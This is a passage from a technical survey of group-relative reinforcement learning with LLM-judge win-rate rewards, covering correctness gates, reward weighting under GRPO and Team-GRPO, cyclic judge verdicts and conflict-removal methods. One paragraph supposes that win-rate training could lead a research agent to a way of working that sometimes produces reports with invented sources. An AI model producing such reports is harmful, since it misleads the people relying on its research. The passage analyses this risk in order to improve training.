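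They also limit the advantages directly, so that an incorrect answer never gets more than +0.001 and a correct one never gets less than −0.001. When every answer in a group is wrong, training can then discourage the worst answers but barely encourage the best. This gives up the positive signal from promising failures, which Wu and colleagues found useful. The advantages in a group also no longer sum to zero.

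### Ranking only the answers that pass

A gate is stricter than an added term, because answers that fail it are excluded from the comparison. Jia and colleagues use one for image questions with known answers. A wrong answer gets 0, and a correct answer gets 1 + (win rate − 1/2), where the win rate is its win rate among the correct answers. The judge ranks all the correct answers in one pass, and the win rates are calculated from that ranking.

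This gate fixes the first two problems. The ranking part averages zero, so the mean reward equals the share of correct answers and the training curve is informative again. A group with no correct answers has no winner. On five benchmarks, the model answered 54.7% of questions correctly with reasoning that supported the answer, compared with 52.3% when the same judge graded each answer alone and 47.4% with the answer key alone.

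However, the gate needs a reliable check, which open-ended tasks often lack, and it provides no training signal when every answer in a group fails. It also leaves fewer answers to compare. If three of eight answers pass, each win rate rests on two comparisons, and the standard error for a median answer rises to 0.35.

A correct answer can even have a negative advantage. The lowest-ranked correct answer gets a reward of 0.5, which is below the group mean once more than half the answers are correct. With six correct answers out of eight, its advantage before division is −0.25. Jia and colleagues intend this as a penalty for weak reasoning, whereas Niu and colleagues set limits to prevent it.

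*Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026) uses a softer gate for groups in which every final answer is wrong. Its code checks each answer's reasoning against a fixed standard and leaves the rewards unchanged if fewer than half of the answers pass. If at least half pass but some fail, the passing answers get 0.75 and the failing ones get 0.25. This avoids choosing a winner when most answers fail the check, but it doesn't rank the answers that pass.

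### Comparing only where the absolute reward ties

Another option is to use the absolute reward when it distinguishes between answers and compare them only when it ties. *Reasoning Arena* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this, comparing answers only in groups that are all correct or all wrong. The judge then can't override an answer key, and fewer comparisons are needed. But all-wrong groups again have winners, and the judge's assessment of the reasoning doesn't affect rewards in mixed groups.

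The tie rule suits an exact check better than a pointwise judge. In Landesberg's test, at least two of the four answers shared the top score on 99% of prompts, so the rule would require comparisons on almost every prompt. Where the scores did differ, the rule would accept the difference without a comparison, even though it might be due to chance.

Absolute scores from a judge can also be too generous to serve as a standard. *QUEST* (2026), a system that trains research agents, found that pointwise scores were about 1 in roughly half of cases. It then tried comparing each answer with a fixed report from a teacher model, another reference from outside the group. The policy was still weaker than the teacher, and the judge marked nearly every answer as a loss.

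## What is being maximised when the reward is a win rate?

Reinforcement learning normally raises the expected reward. It can't do so with win rates from a full round robin, because the mean reward of every group is 1/2, however good the policy is. Models trained on win rates still improve, because GRPO moves the policy towards answers with a high p(y), the probability that y beats another answer from the current policy.

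In November 2026, Gao and colleagues worked out what GRPO does with any reward that depends on the group. Their result implies that a win rate is safe to use on its own, but that its weight changes when a developer adds it to other rewards.

### An answer's effect on its groupmates

Write own(y) for the reward that an answer y can expect for itself, and ext(y) for its externality, the total expected reward of its groupmates. Gao and colleagues prove that, on average, the usual methods all move the policy in a direction of the form

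g_α = average over y of (own(y) + α × ext(y)) × ∇log π(y),

and that, apart from step size, they differ only in the number α:

| Update | α |
|---|---|
| True gradient of the group's mean reward | 1 |
| REINFORCE, the basic method with no group baseline | 0 |
| RLOO, and GRPO without division by the standard deviation | −1/(K − 1) |

Let R be the total reward of the group. A change in the policy changes the probability of all K answers, so the gradient of the expected total is the average of R × Σ ∇log π(y_k). In the term for one answer y_k, averaging over everything else that could vary replaces R with own(y_k) + ext(y_k). All K terms are equal, so dividing by K to get the mean reward gives g_1 as the true gradient.

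RLOO replaces R with r_k − (sum of the other rewards)/(K − 1). The same averaging gives own(y_k) − ext(y_k)/(K − 1), which is the third row of the table. GRPO's advantage is (K − 1)/K times RLOO's, so the two have the same direction.

The usual argument for baselines, as in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026), relies on the other samples being independent of y_k. The samples are independent, but their rewards depend on y_k if a judge has compared them with it. With pointwise scores, ext(y) is constant and the value of α makes no difference.

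When α is negative, GRPO penalises an answer for raising its groupmates' rewards and favours it for lowering them. Gao and colleagues describe this as a zero-sum tournament, because each answer's payoff is its reward minus the others' average reward, and these payoffs sum to zero.

For win rates, own(y) = p(y) and ext(y) = K/2 − p(y). Adding them with weight α gives

own(y) + α × ext(y) = (1 − α) × p(y) + a constant.

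At α = 1 only the constant remains, so the mean reward never changes and the true gradient is zero. At α = −1/(K − 1) the coefficient of p(y) is K/(K − 1), which is positive, so GRPO makes answers with a high p(y) more probable.

A direct calculation gives the same direction without the theorem. The group mean is always 1/2, so subtracting it from the win rates leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The expected contribution of each answer is therefore p(y) × ∇log π(y). GRPO's advantages are (K − 1)/K times RLOO's, which cancels the factor K/(K − 1). That factor matters only when the win rate is used alongside a second reward.

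### Beating the current policy

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The good one always beats the bad one, and two copies of the same answer tie, which counts as half a win. If the policy gives the good answer 30% of the time, that answer's expected win rate against the policy is p = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1/2 = 0.85, and the bad answer's is p = 0.35. The average of the two, weighted by how often the policy gives each answer, is 0.5.

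After some training, the policy gives the good answer 90% of the time. The two values are now 0.55 and 0.05, and their average, weighted by how often the policy gives each answer, is again 0.5. But the new policy would beat the old one 80% of the time.

*Ordinal Credit Assignment* proves the general result that the expected update is the gradient of the win rate against a frozen copy of the current policy. Each training step replaces the copy. The true gradient of the mean reward is zero because it treats the opponent as changing along with the policy, so every gain on one side is a loss on the other.

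When each answer has a fixed quality and the judge always prefers the better one, *Ordinal Credit Assignment* shows that the update for this objective stops only when all the answers the policy still gives are equally good. Only a policy restricted to the best answers is stable, meaning that if a little probability moves to a worse answer, training reverses the change. The best answers can still lose probability during training, as they were doing in 3.2% of 200,000 randomly generated cases. This can happen when a second-best answer is already common and beats most of the rest, so that it gains faster than the best one. If the judge's preferences are cyclic, the update can rotate instead of settling.

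An option can also win most comparisons and still be worse on average. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* gives the example of a safe option that is always worth 0 and a risky one that is worth 1 with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise. The risky option is worth −1.1 on average, but it wins 90% of the comparisons, so win-rate training favours it. A research agent could face the same choice if one way of working usually produced a slightly better report but occasionally produced one with invented sources. Each bad report would count as a single loss, however bad it was.

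Pointwise scores don't always prevent this. In the same study's simulations, GRPO with the real scores also chose the risky option in all 20 runs. Only the version that did not divide by the standard deviation chose the safe one.

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, explain how division can turn scores into comparisons. In a group of two, the better answer's advantage is +1 and the other's is −1, whether their scores differ by 0.01 or by 20. The expected advantage of the new policy's answers is then

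P(new beats old) − P(old beats new),

or 2 × P(new beats old) − 1 if there are no ties. With K = 2, standard GRPO therefore has a pairwise-preference objective even when the judge scores each answer alone. Up to constants, it is the preference part of the objective in Nash learning from human feedback, a method designed for pairwise preferences. In very large groups, the objective becomes the gain in average score divided by the standard deviation of the old policy's scores, so the size of the differences between answers counts again.

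Vojnovic and Yun also calculate where training settles when a penalty of strength β keeps the policy close to a reference model. They ignore GRPO's limit on the size of a step, which does not affect where the policy comes to rest. For two possible answers and K = 2, let γ be the probability that the judge prefers a to b minus the probability that it prefers b to a, with γ above zero, and let c = β/γ. The final probability of a is

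π(a) = ½ × [1 − c + √((1 − c)² + 4c × π_ref(a))],

where π_ref(a) is its probability under the reference model. With β = 0.04, which the paper gives as the default in a widely used training library, the formula yields:

| Judge prefers a to b | Final probability of a, from 10% in the reference model | Final probability of a, from 50% in the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the time | 66% | 84% |
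| 95% of the time | 96% | 98% |

A judge's slight preference for an answer can make that answer the policy's usual choice. This is useful if the preference reflects quality, but harmful if it reflects a bias, such as one towards longer answers. A stronger penalty would limit the harm, but would also limit real improvements.

### Adding a win rate to other rewards

Developers often combine a win rate with a pointwise reward, for instance for correct answers or the right format, and some might add a bonus for diversity. Suppose the total reward is

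r_k = f(y_k) + λ × average of M(y_k, y_j) over the groupmates j,

where f is the pointwise reward, λ is a weight and M is any quantity computed from a pair of answers. Every such M is the sum of two parts:

- the symmetric part, S(y, y′) = (M(y, y′) + M(y′, y))/2, which gives both answers the same amount;
- the antisymmetric part, A(y, y′) = (M(y, y′) − M(y′, y))/2, which gives one answer what it takes from the other.

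The distance between two answers is the same in either order, so a bonus for distance is purely symmetric. A verdict of 1 or 0 can be written as 1/2 ± 1/2. The constant 1/2 has no effect on training, and the remaining ±1/2 is antisymmetric.

The symmetric part adds as much to the groupmates' total as to the answer itself, on average, while the antisymmetric part takes from them what it gives to the answer. The symmetric part therefore has weight 1 + α in the update and the antisymmetric part has weight 1 − α. Next to a pointwise reward of weight 1, and with λ = 1, the weights are:

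| Update | Pointwise reward | Win rate | Diversity bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| True gradient of the mean reward | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| GRPO, any K | 1 | K/(K − 1) | (K − 2)/(K − 1) |
| GRPO, K = 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| GRPO, K = 8 | 1 | 1.14 | 0.86 |

To see where the last row comes from, suppose that one answer in a group of eight differs from the other seven, which are identical. Each answer's diversity bonus is the share of its groupmates that it differs from, so the unusual answer gets 1 and each of the others gets 1/7. The unusual answer adds 2 to the group's total bonus, and this is its weight in the true gradient. RLOO weights it by its own bonus minus the average of the others, which is 1 − 1/7 = 6/7, or 0.86.

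Suppose this answer also beats the other seven, which tie among themselves. Its win rate is 1 and theirs are 3/7. Compared with a group in which every answer ties, it gains 1/2 and the others together lose 1/2, so the total is unchanged. RLOO credits it with 1 − 3/7 = 4/7, which is 8/7 of the 1/2 it gained. GRPO shrinks these credits and those for the pointwise reward by the same factor, so the proportions stay the same.

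With K = 2, the win rate counts double, but the diversity bonus disappears when GRPO subtracts the mean, because two different answers both get the full bonus. Two excellent but different answers then have the same advantages as two copies of one excellent answer.

The win rate's effective weight therefore differs from the coefficient λ set in the code. With λ fixed, increasing the group size from 2 to 8 reduces this weight, relative to the pointwise reward, from 2λ to 1.14λ. The effect is slight in larger groups. Jia and colleagues, who add a ranking reward to a correctness reward, use K = 8 and λ = 1, so their ranking reward has 8/7 of its nominal weight before any division by the standard deviation. This difference is unlikely to matter much.

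Some win-rate formulas also contain an unintended symmetric part. *Pref-GRPO* counts only outright wins. If the judge may declare ties, a decisive comparison adds one point to the pair's total and a tie adds none, so the two answers share a bonus whenever the judge picks a winner. An answer that wins half of its comparisons and loses the other half gets 1/2, while one that ties every comparison gets 0. Training would then favour answers with a mix of wins and losses over answers that consistently tie. Counting a tie as half a win removes this bonus.

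Min–max scaling, which *Tournament-GRPO* applies to its tournament points, can also make the total vary. It leaves win rates of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 unchanged, with a total of 2, but turns 1, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3 into 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a total of 1. When the total varies, the factor K/(K − 1) is no longer exact.

Dividing by the standard deviation complicates the weights further. At K = 2 the diversity bonus still cancels. For larger groups, Gao and colleagues found no closed formula and computed the effect numerically. In one example with K = 4 and a diversity bonus, the best option ends with a probability of 0.875 without the division and 0.686 with it.

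### Team-GRPO, and why it would erase a win rate

Gao and colleagues propose a correction called Team-GRPO, which follows the true gradient of the group's mean reward. It credits each answer with what it adds to the group:

A_k = R(whole group) − K/(K − 1) × R(group without answer k),

where R is the total reward, recomputed as if the answers in the brackets were the entire group. For rewards built from pairs of answers, this takes no extra judge calls. In the example of one unusual answer among eight, the diversity bonuses total 2 with that answer and 0 without it, so its advantage is 2. Each of the seven identical answers gets −2/7. With K = 2, only one answer remains after the removal and has nothing to differ from, so Team-GRPO uses an estimated baseline instead.

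The formula gives every answer an advantage of zero when the reward is a win rate. The win rates of eight answers sum to 4 and those of seven sum to 3.5, so each advantage is 4 − (8/7) × 3.5 = 0. The same happens for any group of three or more answers, whatever the verdicts.

*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar cancellation for zero-sum games. If one output plays both sides of a game and both results enter the same GRPO group, its two advantages are equal and opposite, so the game has no effect on training. The paper avoids this by scoring each output on how close its proposed strategies are to an equilibrium. Win rates in ordinary GRPO don't cancel this way because each answer is credited only with its own side of each comparison.

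The mean reward of the group is therefore the wrong target for a pure win rate. Gao and colleagues accept that a designer may want α = 0, which credits each answer with its own reward and holds the groupmates fixed. Their estimator for this case uses a baseline based on the groupmates' rewards, recomputed without that answer. For win rates, this baseline is 1/2, the same value GRPO subtracts. This is why they describe the win rates in *Pref-GRPO* as amplified by K/(K − 1) but "harmless alone".

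Team-GRPO would remove the win rate from a mixed reward and keep the rest. Because advantages can be added, a developer could apply Team-GRPO to the pointwise and diversity terms, then add the win rate's coefficient times (win rate − 1/2). Alternatively, the developer could keep GRPO without the division and adjust the coefficients. With K = 8, multiplying the win rate's coefficient by 7/8 and the diversity bonus's by 7/3 gives the intended weights of 1 and 2.

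Adjusting the coefficient on a diversity bonus can't restore the bonus at K = 2, where GRPO gives it no weight. Adjustment also fails at any group size for rewards that multiply an answer's quality by its distance from the others. When two answers are far apart, the better one gets the larger bonus, so the product has both symmetric and antisymmetric parts, and a single coefficient can't correct both.

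Gao and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen3.5-9B. In the most controlled test, the model chose among four options of known quality and received a bonus for diversity. In all 12 runs with an exact prediction, the final probabilities differed from it by a total of at most 0.02 across the four options. With K = 2, GRPO put all the probability on the best option even when the diversity bonus had five times the weight of quality.

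A second test trained the model to reproduce the spread of human answers to opinion surveys. With K = 2, GRPO raised the squared error from 0.20 to 0.49 because the model gave the majority answer nearly every time, while Team-GRPO lowered it to 0.08. In a third test, on open-ended prompts, GRPO with K = 2 reduced the number of distinct answers in ten samples from 4.33 to 2.65, while Team-GRPO raised it to 4.56. However, GRPO's first sample scored higher on quality, at 9.04 against 8.51, so its bias matters little when a developer wants only one good answer.

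These experiments concern diversity and distribution matching. Gao and colleagues checked the formula for antisymmetric rewards by exact calculation on small sets of answers, but did not train a model on a pairwise judge's win rates.

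## What do cyclic verdicts do to the advantages?

A judge's verdicts form a cycle when answer a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, so no ranking of the three agrees with all the verdicts. In a group of three, each answer has one win and one loss, so every win rate is 1/2 and every advantage is zero. The group has no effect on training, which is reasonable because no answer won more often than the others.

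Larger groups seldom cancel out like this. If the group has an even number of answers and the judge declares no ties, they never do, because each answer takes part in an odd number of comparisons and can't win exactly half of them. A group of four has only four possible sets of win counts:

| Wins of the four answers | Cyclic triples | Share of groups if the judge flips a coin | Win rate minus the mean | GRPO advantage |
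|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0 | 37.5% | ±0.50, ±0.17 | ±1.34, ±0.45 |
| 3, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 12.5% | +0.50, then −0.17 three times | +1.73, then −0.58 three times |
| 2, 2, 2, 0 | 1 | 12.5% | +0.17 three times, then −0.50 | +0.58 three times, then −1.73 |
| 2, 2, 1, 1 | 2 | 37.5% | +0.17 twice, −0.17 twice | +1 twice, −1 twice |

A cyclic triple is any three answers whose verdicts form a cycle. One mistake by the judge is enough to produce each of the cyclic rows. Suppose the true order is a, b, c, d:

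- If d beats a, the win counts are 2, 2, 1, 1. Answers a and b both get +1, and c and d both get −1.
- If c beats a, the counts are 2, 2, 2, 0, and the top three answers get the same advantage.
- If d beats b, the counts are 3, 1, 1, 1. The advantage of a rises from 1.34 to 1.73, although none of its own results has changed.

A mistake between neighbours, such as c beating b, creates no cycle, only a clear order with those two answers swapped. In general, reversing one verdict in a clear order creates one cyclic triple for each answer ranked between the two. Cycles therefore reveal large mistakes but not those between neighbours, which are more likely because neighbours are closest in quality.

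### Cycles shrink the spread of win rates

A formula by the statisticians Kendall and Smith gives the number of cyclic triples, T, from the win counts alone. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use it to check rankings made by language models. If answer i has s_i wins and there are no ties,

T = K(K − 1)(K − 2)/6 − Σ s_i(s_i − 1)/2.

The first term is the number of triples in the group. In every triple without a cycle, exactly one answer beats both others, and an answer with s_i wins beats both others in s_i(s_i − 1)/2 triples. Subtracting these counts for all answers leaves the number of cyclic triples.

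The same formula gives the spread of the win counts. They add up to K(K − 1)/2, so rearranging it gives

Σ s_i² = K(K − 1)(2K − 1)/6 − 2T.

Dividing by K and subtracting the square of the mean, which is (K − 1)/2, gives

variance of the win counts = (K² − 1)/12 − 2T/K.

Each cyclic triple lowers the variance by 2/K. For K = 4, the variance is 1.25 with no cyclic triples, 0.75 with one and 0.25 with two.

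Kendall and Smith defined a "coefficient of consistency", 1 − T/T_max, where T_max is the largest number of cyclic triples possible for that K. It is 1 for a clear order and 0 for the most contradictory verdicts. For a given group size, the variance of the win rates depends only on T, so their standard deviation and this coefficient can each be calculated from the other. When GRPO divides by the standard deviation, it removes the one part of the reward that reflects how consistent the verdicts were.

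The effect is easiest to see with a judge that picks the better answer with the same probability p on every pair. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments*, give a result which implies that a share p(1 − p) of all triples is cyclic on average. For a coin flip, that is a quarter. In a group of eight, which has 56 triples, the variance formula then gives:

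| Judge picks the better answer | Cyclic triples, on average | Typical distance of a win rate from 1/2 | Typical size of a GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 90% | 5.0 | 0.29 | 1 |
| 75% | 10.5 | 0.23 | 1 |
| 50% | 14 | 0.19 | 1 |

("Typical" here means the root mean square.) With the division, a group judged at random moves the policy as strongly as a group judged perfectly. Dropping the division is only a partial defence, because the random group still moves the policy 58% as strongly as the perfect one, or 42% as strongly in a group of 16.

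A low T doesn't mean the verdicts are right, since a judge that always prefers the longer answer never produces a cycle. A judge can also be consistent within one table but produce a different table the next time. Pokharel and colleagues had three models compare homeless households and emergency patients to decide who should get help first. The Llama model's verdicts were the most consistent within a run, but the Qwen model's rankings were the most stable from one run to the next.

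### Copies of one answer can reverse the order

When verdicts are cyclic, an answer's reward depends on how often the other answers appear in the group. Suppose again that a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, and that two copies of the same answer tie. The policy generates four answers, so at least one of them must appear twice or more:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate in the group a, b, c, c | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 each |
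| GRPO advantage | −1.41 | +1.41 | 0 |
| Win rate in the group a, a, b, c | 1/2 each | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| GRPO advantage | 0 | −1.41 | +1.41 |

Answer b goes from first place to last, although the judge gives the same verdict on every pair in both groups. In any group made up of these three answers, b gets a positive advantage exactly when there are more copies of c than of a.

This can't happen if every verdict is decisive and follows a single ranking. If b ranks above c, b beats c and everything that c beats, so b has the higher win rate whatever else is in the group, and copies change only the size of the gap.

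Graded verdicts are more fragile, because duplicates can change which response scores highest even without a cycle. In the earlier example, y beat both x and z by 3 to 2, but x had the highest Borda score. Three extra copies of x would lower its win rate from 0.70 to 0.58, below y's 0.60.

### Ranks and ratings can create an order that isn't there

Methods that turn results into ranks have to put tied answers in some order. In a three-way cycle, win rates give all three answers an advantage of zero, but ranks without ties give +1.22, 0 and −1.22, and which answer gets which advantage depends entirely on the tie-break. Pokharel and colleagues, discussing people waiting for housing or treatment, write that a rank based on cyclic verdicts depends on arbitrary features of how the contradictions are resolved.

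The direct comparison between tied answers only sometimes breaks the tie. With win counts of 2, 2, 1, 1, it separates both pairs. With 3, 1, 1, 1 or 2, 2, 2, 0, the three tied answers form a cycle, so each has beaten one of the others and lost to one. A random tie-break adds only noise, while one based on length or a pointwise score adds that criterion's bias. The simplest solution is to give tied answers the average of their ranks. In a group of four, this always gives the same GRPO advantages as win rates.

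Elo ratings can depend on the order in which verdicts are processed. In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu and colleagues compute their Elo baseline by going through the verdicts repeatedly until no update exceeds 0.01 points or they have made 100 passes. In a three-way cycle, every update remains at about 17 points, so the procedure never converges. If each pass starts with *a*'s win over *b* and ends with its loss to *c*, the ratings at the end of each pass settle with *a* about 17 points below the other two. Min–max scaling stretches that gap to the full range, and GRPO then gives *a* an advantage of −1.41 and the others +0.71, although all three have identical records.

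### How often do judges contradict themselves?

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for cycles in AlpacaEval, a collection of instructions with answers from many models. They chose four sets of three models, some far apart in quality and some close, and had each of two judges compare the three answers to each instruction in pairs. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the resulting probabilities.

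| Models being compared | Contradictory verdicts, GPT-4-Turbo | Contradictory verdicts, GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Large gap, then large gap | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| Large gap, then small gap | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Small gap, then large gap | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| Small gap, then small gap | 8.5% | 20.9% |

The weaker judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, came close to the 25% expected from coin flips. Position bias explains much of this. For more than 96% of instructions, swapping the order of the responses changed at least one of its three preferences. GPT-4-Turbo was more consistent, and judging both orders instead of choosing one at random cut its contradictions by 17% to 44%.

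Both of these judges are old, but newer ones also produce cycles. Liu and colleagues had several models compare groups of four answers from RewardBench2, a benchmark for judges, and allowed ties. Depending on the model, between 5% and 9% of the groups contained a cycle, with 5.0% for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. If coin flips decided every comparison, with no ties, 62.5% of groups would contain one. Each RewardBench2 group had one good answer and three rejected ones. Answers sampled from a single policy are closer in quality, so groups of them may well contain more cycles.

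The rate of cycles also depends on the judge's instructions. When Qwen3-32B was the judge, a prompt that told it to declare a tie whenever in doubt produced cycles in 2.3% of groups, while a more decisive prompt produced them in 6.7%. But the decisive prompt was more accurate, at 85.7% against 76.8%, so a developer can't choose a prompt by its cycle rate alone.

A larger group is more likely to contain a cycle because it has more triples. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the judges assessed coherence, 0.8% to 4.1% of triples were cyclic, but between a third and a half of the documents had at least one cycle. For fluency, one judge produced cycles in two thirds of the documents. The cycles were concentrated in a few documents. For most combinations of judge and criterion, a typical document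 had no cycles, but Mistral Small produced 17 cyclic triples out of 56 on its worst document, more than coin flips would produce on average.

The number of cycles depends heavily on how a method combines the verdicts from the two orders. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, counted a verdict that flipped with the order as a tie. They tested six judges on 200 school texts, which teachers had compared for readability, and on 200 student essays. Strict cycles made up 0.0% of triples for every judge on both datasets. Xu and colleagues still found cycles after swapping the order because they averaged the probabilities, so even a slight lean counted as a preference.

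The tie rule removes cycles by discarding many verdicts. On the school texts, the judges chose the same text in both orders this often:

| Judge | All pairs | Closest quarter of pairs | Furthest quarter of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 78% | 72% | 90% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80% | 66% | 96% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 84% | 73% | 97% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 57% | 96% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22% | 9% | 46% |

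The direction of the bias depended on the material too. When GPT-5.4-mini gave contradictory verdicts, it favoured the first text in 97% of cases on the school texts but only 3% on the essays.

Brocai and Becker argue that people worry too much about such contradictions. Under the Bradley–Terry model, two answers of similar strength each have nearly an even chance of winning, so a flipped verdict between them is expected and hardly changes the final ranking. Across their 12 combinations of judge and dataset, consistency on the pairs furthest apart correlated at 0.90 with how well the judge reproduced the human ranking. For the closest pairs, the correlation was only 0.25 and not statistically significant.

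That argument is weaker in group-relative training. In a ranking of 200 varied texts, many pairs are far apart and anchor the order, whereas the answers in a group come from one policy and are often close together. GRPO also rescales any small differences that remain. The policy may therefore learn mostly from close pairs, which hardly matter for a long ranking.

Judges of images contradict themselves more often. *TASTE* (2026) tested six open vision-language models on pairs of graphic designs. When the order was reversed, between 44% and 87% of verdicts followed the position instead of the design. Within the Qwen3-VL family, the rate was 78% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 46% for the 32-billion version. Even when a judge chose the same design in both orders, it agreed with the majority of designers only 55% to 66% of the time.

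The problem also appears when a judge picks from more than two images. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a Qwen judge chose the best of three or four images for 300 prompts. It picked the first image in 44.8% of calls, compared with 27.8% for an even spread, and its choice changed with the order on 54% of prompts. Replacing the labels A, B and C with codes that suggest no order didn't help. Training can reduce the problem. *VisionQ* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter judge on every rotation of the options. The judge reached 61.0% accuracy on questions about computer-vision results, while a 26-billion-parameter model from the same family reached 56.5%.

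*GenArena* (2026), a method for evaluating image generators, also records a tie if the verdicts from the two orders disagree. With a judge like those in *TASTE*, most of the table would be ties, and standard GRPO would amplify the few decisive verdicts to full strength.

### Removing the conflicting verdicts

Liu and colleagues propose to delete verdicts that conflict with the rest before computing rewards. Their method, Topological Consensus Rewards, works as follows:

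1. The judge compares every pair in the group. Each win becomes an arrow from winner to loser, and ties produce no arrow.
2. A greedy procedure puts the answers in order. It moves any answer that has lost to none of the remaining ones to the front, and any that has beaten none of them to the back. When neither kind is left, it takes the answer with the most wins minus losses and places it next from the front.
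3. The method deletes every verdict in which a lower-placed answer beat a higher-placed one.
4. Each answer's reward is its wins minus its losses among the verdicts that remain. GRPO then normalises these rewards as usual.

The method tries to keep as many verdicts as possible without any cycles. Finding the best solution is computationally hard for large groups, so the method uses a greedy shortcut. This takes less than a millisecond for a group of eight, which is negligible compared with the time the judge takes.

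In the earlier case, the true order is a, b, c, d but d beats a. Deleting that one verdict restores the order and gives rewards of 2, 1, −1 and −2, or advantages of about 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. Win rates would give a and b the same advantage, so here the method recovers their order when win rates would not.

But the greedy procedure may not find this solution. Answers a and b both have two wins and one loss, so the procedure could start with either. If it starts with b, it deletes two verdicts, including a's correct win over b, and puts b first. For a group of four, a program could check all 24 orders and find the single deletion.

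In a group of three, all the answers in a cycle have the same record, so the method deletes one of the three verdicts arbitrarily and produces advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22. If the judge is right 90% of the time, a cycle most likely contains a single error, and an arbitrary deletion removes an error only 37% of the time. Win rates are safer here because they give all three answers an advantage of zero. Liu and colleagues also note that the method discriminates less well in groups of three.

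They tested the method in the same experiment as the win-rate and Elo rewards compared earlier, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. They also trained a smaller model with GSPO, an algorithm closely related to GRPO.

| | Pointwise scores | Win rates | Conflicts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard, 14B model | 48.4 | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| MT-Bench, first turn, 14B | 7.93 | 7.58 | 8.06 |
| MT-Bench, second turn, 14B | 7.39 | 7.10 | 7.54 |
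| WritingBench, 14B | 8.12 | 8.44 | 8.56 |
| Arena-Hard, 8B model | 50.2 | 51.9 | 52.5 |
| MT-Bench, first turn, 8B | 7.32 | 6.89 | 7.46 |
| MT-Bench, second turn, 8B | 6.43 | 6.66 | 6.79 |
| WritingBench, 8B | 7.86 | 8.39 | 8.37 |

Removing conflicts beat win rates in seven of the eight comparisons. The 1.3-point gain on Arena-Hard is only about two standard errors, but the first-turn gains on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, are several times larger than the variation between runs. Removing conflicts also beat win rates under all four judge prompts that Liu and colleagues tried, by 0.8 to 1.7 points on Arena-Hard.

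It is less certain that deleting verdicts caused the improvement. In a group without cycles, the method deletes nothing, so it gives the same advantages as win rates that count a tie as half a win. With the prompt used for training, the judge produced cycles in 6.7% of groups on RewardBench2. About 8% of comparisons ended in a tie, so if ties fell at random, roughly 40% of groups of four would contain at least one. Liu and colleagues took their win-rate baseline from *Pref-GRPO*, whose formula gives no credit for a tie. If they kept that rule, the difference in how ties count would affect many more groups than the deletions do.

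The HodgeRank result suggests the same. HodgeRank also counts ties properly but deletes nothing, and it scored 52.5% on Arena-Hard, 0.4 points below conflict removal and well within the variation between runs. Deleting a random verdict from each cycle gave 51.6%, the same as win rates, and reversing a random one gave 51.0%. A direct test would compare conflict removal with win rates that count a tie as half a win, and measure how often the rewards differ.

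Gupta and Kumar tested a similar repair outside training. They searched for the exact order that contradicts the fewest verdicts and compared it with human rankings of the eight summarisation systems. This order agreed with the human rankings slightly better than win rates did for one judge, slightly worse for another, and equally well for the other two. With only eight systems, each of those differences amounts to one pair changing order, so the test couldn't have detected a small benefit.

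### Was the deleted verdict a mistake?

Deleting verdicts makes sense if the answers have a true order and cycles come from random errors. Liu and colleagues simulated these conditions with groups of 8 to 12 answers and found that 85% of the verdicts their method deleted were errors, compared with 20% of all verdicts. The simulations do not show whether real judges' verdicts meet these conditions.

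Some evidence suggests that most cycles are noise. They are more common among answers of similar quality, where GPT-4-Turbo's preferences are also less stable. In Brocai and Becker's data, they disappeared once unstable verdicts were counted as ties.

Other evidence suggests that some cycles reflect the judge's actual preferences, for instance because it weighs conflicting criteria differently from pair to pair. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo still produced some cycles on instructions where all three of its preferences stayed the same after the responses switched order. Asking it to reason step by step reduced its position bias but increased the number of cycles, which suggests that position bias isn't the only cause. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may delete valid preferences in such cases.

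Repeating the comparisons can help show whether a cycle is random noise or a stable feature of the judge. If all three verdicts were coin flips, a repeat would produce the same cycle only one time in eight, so a cycle that keeps returning in both presentation orders is stable. It might still be a bias, so Liu and colleagues suggest checking whether several judges agree on it.

If the cycle is a real preference, no ranking of the three answers is correct, and deleting any verdict to break the cycle picks a winner arbitrarily. Halpern and colleagues describe aiming for a distribution over answers instead of a single best one. For three answers that beat each other in a circle, a natural choice is to give each a third of the probability. Rewarding win rates does not change this policy when the group contains each answer equally often, but it pushes the policy away from equal probabilities whenever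 the group happens to contain an extra copy of one answer.

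## Where does training lead when the judge's preferences are cyclic?

An answer's opponents are sampled from the current policy, so they change as training changes the policy. Suppose again that a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. If the policy mostly produces answer a, it will learn to produce c instead. Once c is common, b wins most often, and once b is common, a wins most often.

In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) worked out what this process achieves. Their algorithm, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), samples several trajectories from one policy and rewards each with its win rate against the others. A trajectory is one complete run of, for example, a simulated robot, and corresponds to an answer.

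### The game behind win rates

SPO treats training as a game between two policies. The judge compares a sample from each, and each player tries to win as often as possible:

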